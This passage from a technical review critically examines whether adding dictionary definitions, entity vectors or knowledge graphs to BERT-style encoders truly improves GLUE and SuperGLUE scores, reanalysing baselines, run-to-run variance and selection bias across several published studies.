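| QNLI | 92.7 | 96.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
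| MNLI | 85.9 | 88.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 77.1 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Average | 83.8 | 87.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

RTE, CoLA and STS-B supply 58% of the gain over BERT-large, and RTE alone supplies more than a quarter.

Chen and colleagues label the whole table as development scores, but on all eight tasks the BERT-large column equals the GLUE test scores that *Improving BERT with Self-Supervised Attention* (2020) lists for BERT-large. The mismatch matters most on STS-B, where development scores are higher than test scores. *Multi-CLS BERT* (2022) gives development scores for a model of BERT-large's size that uses no dictionary, and that model scores 90.1 on STS-B, 72.5 on RTE and 62.4 on CoLA. Against those scores, DictBERT's gains shrink to 1.6 points on STS-B, 4.6 on RTE and 2.3 on CoLA.

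The controls that Chen and colleagues ran themselves are more informative, although they give only averages for them:

| Network beside BERT-large | How its vectors reach the classifier | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.8 |
| Another plain BERT-large | simple sum | 83.9 |
| Another plain BERT-large | weighted, at every layer | 84.1 |
| BERT-large trained on the dictionary by ordinary word hiding | simple sum | 85.5 |
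| DictBERT | simple sum | 86.2 |
| DictBERT | weighted, at every layer | 87.1 |
| DictBERT from three dictionaries | weighted, at every layer | 87.2 |

When a plain BERT-large takes DictBERT's place, the gain is only 0.3 points, so doubling the number of parameters explains little of DictBERT's improvement. These runs presumably used the same recipe and items as DictBERT's, so 84.1 is a safer baseline than the copied scores. DictBERT gains 3.0 points over it.

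With the simple sum, DictBERT beats the plain second network by 2.3 points, and standard training to predict hidden words in the dictionary text accounts for 1.6 of them. Chen and colleagues call this 1.6-point gain marginal, but it is about half of what their full method achieves. They did not include a control network trained for as many extra steps on ordinary text, so the 1.6 points could come from the definitions or from the extra training. Extending the dictionary from 315,000 entries to over a million added only 0.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of definitions kept GLUE scores low.

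Chen and colleagues averaged five runs per task but don't report the spread. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 625 times on RTE, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. An average of five such runs would still have a standard error of about 3 points. The best of the 625 runs scored 77.3, slightly above DictBERT's average, and the best CoLA run scored 67.6. The best of 625 runs isn't directly comparable with an average of five, but the variation between runs makes a 7-point gain on RTE weaker evidence than it looks.

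### Dict-BERT

In *Dict-BERT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea at nearly the same time. They trained a model of BERT-base's size from scratch on Wikipedia and books, appending the Wiktionary definitions of rare words to the text. They defined rare words as the least frequent words that together make up 10% of all word occurrences. There are about 392,000 of these, and Wiktionary defines 253,000 of them. Some of the appended definitions belonged to random words. They trained the model to tell these from the correct definitions, and to give each rare word a vector similar to that of its definition.

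According to the paper's appendix, the plain BERT trained for the same 300,000 steps with the same batch size, though the main text also calls the baseline an off-the-shelf BERT-base. Yu and colleagues tried the dictionary in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in both. The scores are development scores, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | Plain BERT | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
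| MNLI | 84.12 | 84.19 | 84.33 | 84.34 |
| QNLI | 90.69 | 90.94 | 91.02 | 91.20 |
| QQP | 90.75 | 90.68 | 90.69 | 90.81 |
| SST-2 | 92.52 | 92.59 | 92.62 | 92.65 |
| CoLA | 58.89 | 59.16 | 60.44 | 61.68 |
| MRPC | 86.17 | 85.75 | 86.81 | 87.21 |
| RTE | 68.67 | 68.10 | 73.86 | 72.89 |
| STS-B | 89.39 | 88.72 | 89.81 | 89.68 |
| Average | 82.65 | 82.51 | 83.70 | 83.80 |

The full method gains 1.15 points, about a third of DictBERT's gain. Three quarters of the improvement comes from RTE and CoLA, and the average gain on the other six tasks is 0.4 points. The gain on RTE amounts to about 12 more correct answers on the development set.

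Dictionary pretraining alone gives 1.05 of the 1.15 points, with no definitions in the GLUE inputs, so most of the gain does not come from explaining unfamiliar words in the items. On RTE the model does better without definitions in the input, and its score fell as Yu and colleagues defined more of the words. When they let every token attend to each definition, instead of only the word it defines, the model scored below plain BERT on CoLA, RTE, STS-B and MRPC.

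The gain on RTE therefore came from pretraining, but the content of the dictionary may not have caused it. Yu and colleagues also list BERT-TNF, an earlier model by Wu and others that uses no outside source. It stores the contexts in which a rare word has appeared and reuses them when the word recurs. Its RTE score rose from 69.0 to 73.2, the same 4.2-point gain as Dict-BERT's, and its GLUE average rose by 0.8. Better training on rare words could explain both results. An extra objective could too, since matching a definition to a text resembles matching two sentences, and Yu and colleagues had removed BERT's sentence-pair objective from pretraining. A model pretrained with only random definitions would have helped to separate these explanations.

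### KAM-BERT

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Attention with Knowledge-Assisted Attention Maps*, changed how tokens attend to one another. KAM-BERT supplements A, self-attention's table of scores for pairs of tokens, with further tables of the same kind:

- The entity map has a 1 wherever two words belong to the same name, such as "Fine" and "Arts" in "The Academy of Fine Arts", and a 0 elsewhere.
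- The phrase map does the same for words in the same phrase, as a grammar parser divides the sentence.
- The correlation map measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts, log( p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)) ). If each of two words occurs in 1% of texts and both occur in 0.1%, they meet ten times as often as chance predicts, and the value is log 10, about 2.3.

A small learned filter combines these maps with A into a new table S, and the attention weights become

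softmax(αS + (1 − α)A)

with α = 0.2, so the model's own scores still dominate. KAM-BERT also adds a few strongly correlated words that are absent from the sentence. For a search query containing the drug name "glipizide", one of them is "antidiabetic".

Of KAM-BERT's three maps, only the correlation map adds facts from outside the sentence. Bai and colleagues computed it from a commercial search engine's logs of queries and advertisements. The other two maps come from language tools that annotate the sentence itself. KAM-BERT is therefore a weak test of whether GLUE requires world knowledge.

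The KAM-BERT comparison is better controlled than DictBERT's in some ways. Bai and colleagues did their own fine-tuning of the official BERT weights, with no extra pretraining, and got test scores from the GLUE website. They do not say how many seeds they ran. KAM-BERT has 112 million parameters and BERT-base has 109.5 million. The table gives scores for some of the tasks (STS-B as Pearson correlation) and the average that Bai and colleagues report. The last column gives the average recomputed from all nine task scores by GLUE's rule, which first averages the metrics within any task that has two, then averages across tasks.

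| Model | CoLA | STS-B | QNLI | RTE | Reported average | Recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.1 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 67.9 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| KAM-BERT | 53.7 | 86.1 | 90.6 | 67.9 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Without the entity map | 51.7 | 82.8 | 89.7 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Without the phrase map | 53.0 | 83.2 | 90.5 | 67.9 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Without the correlation map | 52.1 | 83.5 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
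| Maps averaged, no learned filter | 53.1 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

The recomputed figures match the reported ones in all but the two most important rows. The recomputed gain is 0.8 points, not the reported 1.2, and half of it comes from CoLA. The same calculation reproduces the reported averages for the larger models, 80.5 for BERT-large and 81.4 for its KAM version.

Bai and colleagues conclude from the ablations that every component helps and that entities help most, but the STS-B results give reason for doubt. Removing any one component lowers the STS-B score by 2.6 to 3.3 points, yet plain BERT, which lacks all of them, scores only 0.4 below the full model. Either the components work only in combination or the full model's STS-B run scored high by chance. The RTE results are also odd, because six differently built models all score exactly 67.9 on 3,000 items, which should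 not happen if each was fine-tuned separately.

A run with α = 0, in which the maps have no influence, scored 51.2 on CoLA, 1.1 points above plain BERT. Bai and colleagues also linked each layer's attention table to the next layer's, and the difference may be due to this link or to chance.

Their baseline is also low, scoring two points below BERT-base's published 52.1 on CoLA. KAM-BERT's mean over the nine figures used above for BERT_CS is 79.8, compared with 79.6 for the published BERT-base scores. The team's own baseline is normally fairer because it shares KAM-BERT's recipe, but the choice of baseline changes the gain by more than half a point. *torchdistill Meets Hugging Face Libraries for Reproducible, Coding-Free Deep Learning Studies* (2023) reports similar differences for BERT-large, whose test scores in a rerun were 1.0 higher on CoLA, 1.2 lower on RTE and 1.5 lower on STS-B than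 those of Devlin and colleagues.

### KnowBert and word senses

WiC, the word-sense task, is the SuperGLUE task that most clearly matches the added knowledge. *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) extends BERT-base with WordNet, which has a separate entry for each sense of a word, and with vectors for 470,000 Wikipedia pages. The resulting model, KnowBert, scores 70.9 on WiC's test set.

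A program first lists the possible entries for each word or phrase, at most 30. For a phrase with vector s, the network scores each candidate entry from the dot product of s with the entry's vector eₖ, together with how common that reading is. It discards low scores, turns the rest into weights wₖ that sum to 1, and adds the weighted entries to the phrase:

s′ = s + Σₖ wₖeₖ

In "the bank of the river", the entry for sloping land should get most of the weight. Every token then attends to the updated phrases. Peters and colleagues placed the Wikipedia step between layers 10 and 11 of BERT's 12 layers, and the WordNet step between layers 11 and 12. The vector for a WordNet entry encodes both its position in WordNet's network of relations and its definition.

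KnowBert learned to choose word senses from SemCor, a collection of texts with the correct WordNet sense marked for each word, and from WordNet's example sentences, excluding those that appear in WiC. The exclusion removes the most direct leak, but KnowBert's training still included a task very close to WiC, so an improvement on WiC is little evidence of improvement on sentiment or entailment.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Peters and colleagues took the BERT scores from other papers:

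| Model | WiC test accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT-base, from WiC's own paper | 65.4 |
| BERT-large, from WiC's own paper | 65.5 |
| BERT-large, from the SuperGLUE paper | 69.5 |
| KnowBert | 70.9 |

KnowBert beats the higher of the two BERT-large scores by about 20 of 1,400 items, or just over one standard error. The two BERT-large scores differ by 4.0 points, almost three times that lead. KnowBert leads BERT-base by a much larger 5.5 points, but the BERT-base score comes from the paper with the lower BERT-large score.

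KnowBert also trained for 1.25 million further updates on text from Wikipedia and books, and it has 7.3 million new trainable parameters and 406 million fixed numbers in its entry vectors. Peters and colleagues gave plain BERT extra training on the same text to compare how well the models predict hidden words, but they do not report that model's WiC results. In their WiC experiments, they used five restarts per setting and averaged the weights over training to reduce variation between restarts. Other researchers later tested KnowBert with random knowledge.

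The original KnowBert paper has no GLUE results. Chen and colleagues list KnowBert at 83.3 on GLUE and credit it with a 2.0-point gain over BERT-base, but their BERT-base scores are test scores. Yu and colleagues measured BERT-base at 82.65 on the development sets. Compared with that score, KnowBert's gain would be about 0.7 points if the two teams used the same metrics.

### Baidu ERNIE 3.0

*ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a knowledge-enhanced Baidu model that took first place on SuperGLUE in July 2021 with a score of 90.6, above the human estimate. The model has 10 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as BERT-large. To add knowledge, a program pairs a triple from Baidu's knowledge graph with an encyclopedia sentence that mentions both of its entities, then hides either the relation in the triple or words in the sentence. The model can use the sentence to restore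 the relation, or the triple to restore the words.

The graph holds more than 50 million facts, but it contributed only 0.7 billion of the roughly 540 billion tokens in the Chinese training collection. The Baidu team compiled a separate set of texts for SuperGLUE, which is in English. The sources they list are Wikipedia, a books collection, news, web pages and stories, with no knowledge graph. The paper doesn't show that the model behind the SuperGLUE score learned from a graph.

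Baidu's Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of the triple objective in a much smaller model, where it added 1.8 and 1.6 points on two Chinese tests of relations between entities. They ran no such comparison on SuperGLUE, where the competitors were separate systems with different data and designs.

ERNIE 3.0's lead was also small. The runner-up, a Google entry that builds on the 11-billion-parameter model T5, scored 90.4. ERNIE 3.0 scored lower than the Google system on BoolQ, COPA, RTE and WiC, the task closest to dictionary knowledge, where it scored 77.4 against 77.9. Its lead comes entirely from CB, where it answered 248 of the 250 test items correctly (99.2%) and the Google system answered 244 (97.6%). On average, the two systems are level over the other seven tasks.

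### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Recent encoders that use entity or dictionary knowledge and report a GLUE or SuperGLUE score are hard to find. Teams that still report these benchmarks mostly look for gains from other sources. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) turns Gemma, Google's text-generation model, into an encoder and tests it on GLUE and all of SuperGLUE except ReCoRD. Shtopko and colleagues changed the pretraining objective. Before fine-tuning on MRPC, STS-B and RTE, they also mixed in weights from a model trained on MNLI, a variant of the step that raised KEPLER's RTE score. Their multilingual version scores 0.9 points lower on GLUE than the English one, almost entirely because it scores 6.6 points lower on CoLA.

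Researchers who add external knowledge to language models now tend to test the models in the field the knowledge comes from. For example, *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) continues the pretraining of BERT and BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, on text generated from UMLS, a large database of medical concepts and their relations, and evaluates the resulting models on biomedical tasks.

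*ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports GLUE scores for a model trained on extra text about manufacturing. The model averages 81.8, against 86.4 for RoBERTa. It scores 50.9 on CoLA, against RoBERTa's 63.6, and 68.1 on RTE, against 78.7. SciBERT, an encoder for scientific text, averages 78.1 in the same table. The RoBERTa scores come from its original paper, so a different fine-tuning recipe may explain part of the gap. But the 12.7-point loss on CoLA is far larger than the differences between recipes for BERT-large. A narrow range of training text is the more likely cause, as with KEPLER's descriptions-only version.

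## One controlled study of eight models and four methods

Most of the gains in published models are complicated by factors such as extra pretraining or a baseline copied from another paper. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems in *Does Knowledge Help General NLU?* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They fine-tuned each of eight pretrained models with and without external knowledge, using nearly the same procedure, and added the knowledge only during fine-tuning.

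The eight models are the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so its large version has only 17 million parameters. ELECTRA is pretrained to spot words that another network has swapped into a text. The ten tasks are the GLUE tasks except WNLI, part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on) and named-entity recognition (finding the names in a text and labelling each as a person, place or organisation).

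Every score is the median of five runs on the development set, with the same five seeds throughout. Reusing the seeds is sensible because Dodge and colleagues found that some starting classifier weights do better than others across several tasks.

Xu and colleagues claim more than their tables support. They conclude that adding knowledge raises scores by 0.46 points on average, helps most on CoLA, SST-2 and RTE, and does not harm performance on other tasks.

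### Four ways to explain a sponge

The paper's example sentence is "The sponge soaked up the water." A language-processing program called spaCy picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and Wiktionary supplies the definitions: "sponge: Any of various marine invertebrates" and "soak: To be saturated with liquid". The sentence is probably about a cleaning sponge, not the sea animal, so the example seems to use the wrong definition of "sponge".

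The simplest method, KT (knowledge as text), appends the definitions to the end of the input. Xu and colleagues also tried inserting each definition directly after its word, but appending always scored higher on GLUE.

Under KT every token can attend to every other, so "water" takes in information about marine invertebrates. KT-Attn appends the same text but restricts attention. As in CoLAKE, a table M of zeros and −∞ controls which tokens can attend to which. Token j may attend to token k, with M = 0, only in these cases:

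- both tokens belong to the sentence;
- both belong to the same definition;
- j is the first token of a word in the sentence, and k belongs to that word's definition.

"Sponge" can therefore attend to its definition, while "water" receives some of that information only indirectly, one layer later, through the updated vector of "sponge". The tokens of a definition cannot attend to the sentence, so the network processes the definition of "sponge" without any information from the sentence.

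The mask comes from *K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which inserted knowledge-graph triples into Chinese text. In its example, a sentence about Tim Cook visiting Beijing becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". The mask stops "Apple" and "China" from attending to each other. It also stops the start marker from attending to "Apple", so information about Apple can reach the marker only through "Cook". Because the insertions push later words back, the model gives "is" the position number it would have directly after "Cook".

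Without the mask, K-BERT scored below plain BERT on a test of legal questions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "knowledge noise", in which too much added material pulls a sentence away from its meaning. Even with the mask, the graphs made no significant difference on four Chinese sentiment datasets because, they argue, emotional words are enough to judge a review. On a Chinese test of recognising names, an encyclopedic graph raised F1 from 93.6 to 95.7.

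The two remaining methods add a vector to the word's input instead of adding text:

c = E + α · MLP(h)

E is the ordinary input vector of the word's first token, h is a vector that carries the knowledge, and MLP is a small trainable network that adapts h to the model's input. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during fine-tuning to a maximum λ of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Pretraining did not include such vectors, so adding them at full weight from the start could disrupt the model.

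For KT-Emb, the language model itself processes "sponge: Any of various marine invertebrates", and h is the resulting vector at "sponge". For KG-Emb, an entity linker called REL selects a TransE vector from Wikidata as h. If REL finds no entity in a sentence, KG-Emb adds nothing to it.

### Where the 0.46 comes from

The table gives the average over the eight GLUE tasks for each plain model, and the change that each method produced.

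| Model | Plain | KT | KT-Attn | KT-Emb | KG-Emb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 85.34 | −0.65 | +0.41 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.37 | −0.06 | +0.40 | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| BERT-base | 82.36 | −1.54 | +0.04 | +0.71 | −0.08 |
| BERT-large | 84.67 | −2.19 | +0.52 | +0.01 | −0.37 |
| ALBERT-base | 83.44 | +0.34 | +0.56 | +0.19 | −0.24 |
| ALBERT-large | 85.65 | −1.39 | +0.17 | +0.44 | −0.14 |
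| ELECTRA-base | 87.00 | −0.36 | +0.43 | +0.07 | −0.39 |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.96 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.40 | −2.00 |
| Mean | 85.97 | −0.78 | +0.25 | +0.17 | −0.40 |

No single method reaches 0.46, and two of the four lower the average. The figure appears to come from taking the best method for each model. These best results are average gains of 0.38 points on the GLUE tasks and 0.56 on the two tagging tasks. ELECTRA-large does worse on GLUE with every method. If its best GLUE result counts as zero instead of a loss of 0.39, the average over all ten tasks is 0.46.

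KT-Attn is the best single method. Its mean gain of 0.25 points is 1.9 standard errors above zero, with the standard error estimated from how much the gain varies between models. This slightly overstates the evidence, because all eight models were evaluated on the same development items, so their results are not independent.

### Choosing the winner on the same items

Choosing the best of several methods by their development scores and then reporting those scores overstates the gain, because the winning score is partly due to lucky runs and that luck would not carry over to new items.

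In *An Empirical Revisiting of Linguistic Knowledge Fusion in Language Understanding Tasks*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned plain RoBERTa-base with several seeds. Its scores varied by 1.6 points on RTE, 0.9 on CoLA, 0.8 on MRPC and at most 0.3 on the other tasks. If these are standard deviations, the average over eight tasks varies by roughly 0.26 points for single runs and 0.14 for medians of five. The best of four random draws lies on average one standard deviation above the mean, so if four methods had no effect, the best would still appear to gain about 0.14 points. Averaging over eight models does not remove this bias, because choosing the best method for each model pushes the result upwards every time.

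The mean GLUE gain is 0.38 when each model gets its best method and 0.25 with KT-Attn alone. Some of this gap may be real, since a method could suit one model better than another. One can test this by choosing the method with the best average on seven models and applying it to the eighth, repeating this for each model. KT-Attn has the best average all eight times, so the estimate stays at 0.25.

The search for settings was also uneven. The plain models, KT and KT-Attn were tuned over three learning rates, while the two vector methods were tuned over nine combinations of learning rate and λ. If the settings made no real difference, the best of nine results would on average lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three about 0.85. KT-Emb's gain of 0.17 points therefore includes a small advantage unrelated to definitions. KG-Emb lost 0.40 points despite the same advantage.

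Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and it also affects current benchmarks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimate that the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots, where some companies tested several private variants and published only the best. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

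The remedy is to choose on one set of items and report scores on another. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split the items into a part for choosing and a part for scoring, then average the results. GLUE's test answers are not public, so *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) splits each development set in half. Splitting leaves fewer items for scoring. Half of RTE's development set is about 139 items, so a single answer moves the score by 0.7 points.

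### Gains and losses by task

The next table averages the changes over the eight models for each task.

| Task | KT | KT-Attn | KT-Emb | KG-Emb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | −0.18 | +0.38 | +0.45 | −1.40 |
| SST-2 | +0.01 | +0.30 | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| MRPC | −3.22 | +0.34 | +0.46 | −0.52 |
| STS-B | −0.52 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.88 |
| QQP | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| MNLI | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
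| QNLI | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| RTE | −2.17 | +1.00 | +0.18 | −0.41 |

With KT-Attn, scores rose on the three tasks that Xu and colleagues single out, but MRPC gained about as much as CoLA and SST-2. RTE accounts for half of KT-Attn's total gain. SST-2 improved most consistently, rising in all eight models, but the average gain was fewer than three additional sentences classified correctly per model.

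The gains are small when counted in correct answers. RoBERTa-base answered 208 of the 277 RTE items correctly without definitions and 211 with KT-Attn, a rise in accuracy from 75.09% to 76.17%. On SST-2, it went from 826 to 827 correct out of 872. Xu and colleagues list 3,000 validation items for RTE and 1,800 for SST-2, but those are the sizes of the test sets, and their scores are consistent with the smaller development sets.

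CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, and about 70% of its sentences are acceptable, so one more correct answer among 1,043 raises the score by roughly 0.2 points. RoBERTa-base's gain of 2.28 points with KT-Attn therefore corresponds to about ten more correct answers.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated how large a difference between two models must be for an experiment to have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. Against the best systems of 2020, the threshold was 1.2 points on the RTE test set and 1.0 on the SST-2 test set. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, so on the smaller development sets it is about 4 points for RTE and 1.5 for SST-2. KT-Attn's largest gains were 2.5 points on RTE and 0.7 on SST-2, well below these development-set thresholds. Card and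 colleagues also point out that when such small experiments do find a significant difference, the measured difference tends to be larger than the real one.

The study's low baselines are another reason for caution. RoBERTa-base without added knowledge scored 60.07 on CoLA and 75.09 on RTE, while the same model scored 63.1 and 79.0 in the experiments of Yu, Xiao and colleagues. Even the best of the four methods raised RoBERTa-base only to 62.89 on CoLA and 76.17 on RTE. On the GLUE average, the two teams' plain RoBERTa-base models differ by 1.0 point, more than twice what KT-Attn added. The comparison within the study is still fair, since the models with and without knowledge share a training recipe. But that recipe may suit these tasks poorly, and a better one might have produced part of the gain without definitions.

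The claim that adding knowledge does no harm holds only if the method can be chosen after seeing the results. KT and KG-Emb each lowered the STS-B score of all eight models. KT also lowered BERT-large's MRPC score by 9.8 points, from 86.27 to 76.47, a difference of 40 of the 408 sentence pairs. On RTE, it lowered the scores of RoBERTa-base, BERT-large and ALBERT-large by about 5 points each.

KG-Emb's largest loss was on CoLA, a grammar task, where ELECTRA-large's score fell from 72.13 to 59.35. That one result accounts for half of the method's average loss. Failed training runs may explain part of it, because *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (2022) reports that ELECTRA-large is unstable in ordinary fine-tuning, with CoLA scores of zero for some seeds. But 59.35 is the median of five runs, so at least three runs scored that or lower, and one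 or two failed runs can't explain the drop alone. The other three methods also lowered the CoLA score of ELECTRA-large, the strongest model in the study, by 1.9 to 3.3 points.

### What the layers keep and what they ignore

Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of useful knowledge inside the networks. They used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a layer's vectors c and the correct label y,

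I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(y | c) is what remains once c is known. A yes/no label with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. If the vectors reveal the label completely, I(c; y) is one bit, and if they reveal nothing, it is zero. I(c; x) measures in the same way how much the vectors still reveal about the input text x.

The approach comes from *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2021), a paper on image recognition. In their normally trained network, information about the label stayed level from layer to layer, while information about the image gradually fell as the network discarded details the task did not need.

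Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so Xu and colleagues estimated them for RoBERTa-base on CoLA by training small extra networks on each layer's vectors. One kind restored masked words, and its errors gave an estimate of I(c; x). The other predicted the label, and its test accuracy gave an estimate of I(c; y). Compared with the plain model, the layers held more information about both the input and the label with KT and KT-Attn, and the later layers held more about the label with all four methods.

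Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge helps the network discard irrelevant information. The measurements do not fit that reading well, because a network that discards more would have a lower I(c; x), and with KT and KT-Attn it was higher. The rise in I(c; y) adds little evidence beyond the task scores. An accuracy measured on the later layers comes close to measuring CoLA performance again, and all four methods had already raised RoBERTa-base's CoLA score. RoBERTa-base is also the most favourable case, since it had the largest CoLA gain of the eight models with each of the four methods.

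A small network that can extract a fact from a layer shows that the fact is present, but the model may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, calls such evidence correlational. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment in which models encoded properties that were only random noise for their task, and separate classifiers detected those properties well above chance.

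The other analysis asks which words matter to the model's decision. It uses DiffMask, a method by De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. At each layer, a small classifier looks at the vectors computed so far and votes on every input word, with 1 for keep and 0 for drop. One vote of 0 is enough to drop a word, so the mask for word j at layer l is the product of the votes up to that layer:

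z = v⁽⁰⁾ · v⁽¹⁾ · … · v⁽ˡ⁾

DiffMask replaces each dropped word with a neutral learned vector and runs the model again. Training pushes the classifiers to drop as many words as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. If the classifier can drop a word at layer 5, the model has in effect identified that word as irrelevant by then. In a question about where the Denver Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, a 24-layer BERT needed 13 to 16 layers to rule out the name of the team's hotel.

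On CoLA, RoBERTa-base with KT-Attn could ignore "not" in one example and "and Sue to stay" in another, neither of which affects whether the sentence is acceptable. Xu and colleagues say this shows that it understands the task better than the plain model. In an RTE example about Jack Kevorkian and the nickname "Dr. Death", the models with KT-Attn and KT-Emb relied more on the words that determine the answer. Across all of CoLA, words of almost every kind stayed important for more layers with KT-Attn, including pronouns and numbers, which never received a definition.

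The last result is the most informative. Adding definitions to some words changes how the network handles the others, as expected when attention mixes all the words of a sentence, but this does not show that the change is an improvement. Xu and colleagues praise the model for ignoring irrelevant words in two sentences, but on average it kept words for longer. Their judgement of the examples also depends on what a person finds sensible, and De Cao and colleagues warn that people cannot tell from an explanation's plausibility whether it reflects the model's real process. On STS-B, where knowledge did not improve the scores, the enriched models still picked out sensible words such as "a boy" and "her baby".

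### Results that recur across the models

The clearest finding is that the four methods had no effect on the three large tasks. QQP, MNLI and QNLI have development sets of about 40,000, 9,800 and 5,500 items, so chance has little effect on their scores. Across the 96 comparisons (eight models, four methods and three tasks), no change exceeds 0.33 points. If definitions or Wikidata vectors helped with paraphrase, inference and question answering in general, the benefit should appear on these tasks. However, these tasks also have the most training data, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit that appears only when labelled examples are scarce.

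How a definition is added matters more than the definition itself. KT and KT-Attn append the same text, but KT-Attn averages 1.03 points higher on GLUE and is ahead in seven of the eight models. On MRPC, the mask raises BERT-large from 76.47 to 87.25, which is 44 more sentence pairs classified correctly. A plausible reason is that paraphrase pairs often differ by only a few words, which added definitions can easily obscure. This agrees with the legal test of Liu and colleagues, so a low score for a knowledge method can reflect noise in the input rather than useless facts.

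Gains were more consistent on tagging tasks than on GLUE. For KT, KT-Attn and KT-Emb, Xu and colleagues tried explaining either the nouns, verbs and adjectives that spaCy found or the entities that the linker found. The table gives the average change in F1 across the eight models. Without added knowledge, the models score between 96.2 and 97.0 on part-of-speech tagging and between 93.7 and 96.3 on named-entity recognition.

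| Method | Parts of speech, spaCy's words | Parts of speech, linked entities | Names, spaCy's words | Names, linked entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT | +0.27 | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.48 |
| KT-Attn | +0.29 | +0.01 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| KT-Emb | +0.25 | +0.06 | +0.82 | +0.50 |
| KG-Emb | – | +0.04 | – | +0.44 |

KT-Emb improved all eight models on both tasks with both ways of choosing words, 32 comparisons in all. KG-Emb improved recognition of names in all eight models, by 0.09 to 0.83 points, although the same vectors lowered the average GLUE scores of seven of them. Such consistent gains are much harder to attribute to chance than a few extra correct answers on RTE.

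The tagging averages that Xu and colleagues report are still slightly high, because for each task they use the better of the two ways of choosing words. RoBERTa-large with KT gains 0.25 points when spaCy's words are used for tagging parts of speech and linked entities for tagging names. The gain is 0.19 points with linked entities for both tasks, and it disappears with spaCy's words for both.

The gains may also come from something other than the content of the definitions. Only words that spaCy tagged as nouns, verbs or adjectives received definitions, so a word with a definition must belong to one of those three classes, and a definition that starts with "To" marks a verb. That is most of the answer to a part-of-speech test. The table fits this explanation, because the gain on parts of speech is 0.25 to 0.29 points with spaCy's words and almost nothing with linked entities.

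A similar problem affects name recognition. Entity linking starts with finding the names, so a model can infer that a word with an entity vector probably begins a name, whatever facts the vector holds. A dictionary definition can suggest that a word is not a name, since most words with definitions are not. Xu and colleagues did not test random definitions and random entity vectors on the same words, which would have separated these clues from the content.

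## A BERT trained to recognise 700,000 entities

When added knowledge leaves GLUE scores unchanged, the model may not have learned that knowledge. To check for this, Broscheit (2020), in *Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking*, trained BERT to identify the entity each token refers to and showed on a separate test that it had learned to do so. He then compared it with plain BERT on GLUE, two question-answering benchmarks and a translation benchmark. Only RTE, the smallest of the eight GLUE tasks that most papers report, clearly improved. RTE scores also rose in several of the studies described earlier, so the task needs a closer look.

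### One output per entity

Instead of the usual separate steps for finding a name and choosing its entry, Broscheit used a single classifier on top of BERT-base. It is a table E with one row of 768 weights for each of the 700,000 entities that occur most often in English Wikipedia. The table holds about 538 million numbers, nearly five times as many as BERT-base itself. If cᵢ is BERT's final vector for token i, the probability that the token refers to entity j is

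pᵢⱼ = s(Eⱼ · cᵢ)

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as in KEPLER's loss. Each entity is a separate yes-or-no question, so the probabilities need not sum to 1.

The training labels come from Wikipedia's links. In a sentence about how the first Thor introduced Asgard, "Thor" links to the article on the film, so the film is the label for that token. Wikipedia's editors often link only the first mention in an article, which leaves many names without a label. A program therefore labelled every unlinked occurrence of any phrase used as a link somewhere, and divided the label among the possible entities according to how often the phrase links to each.

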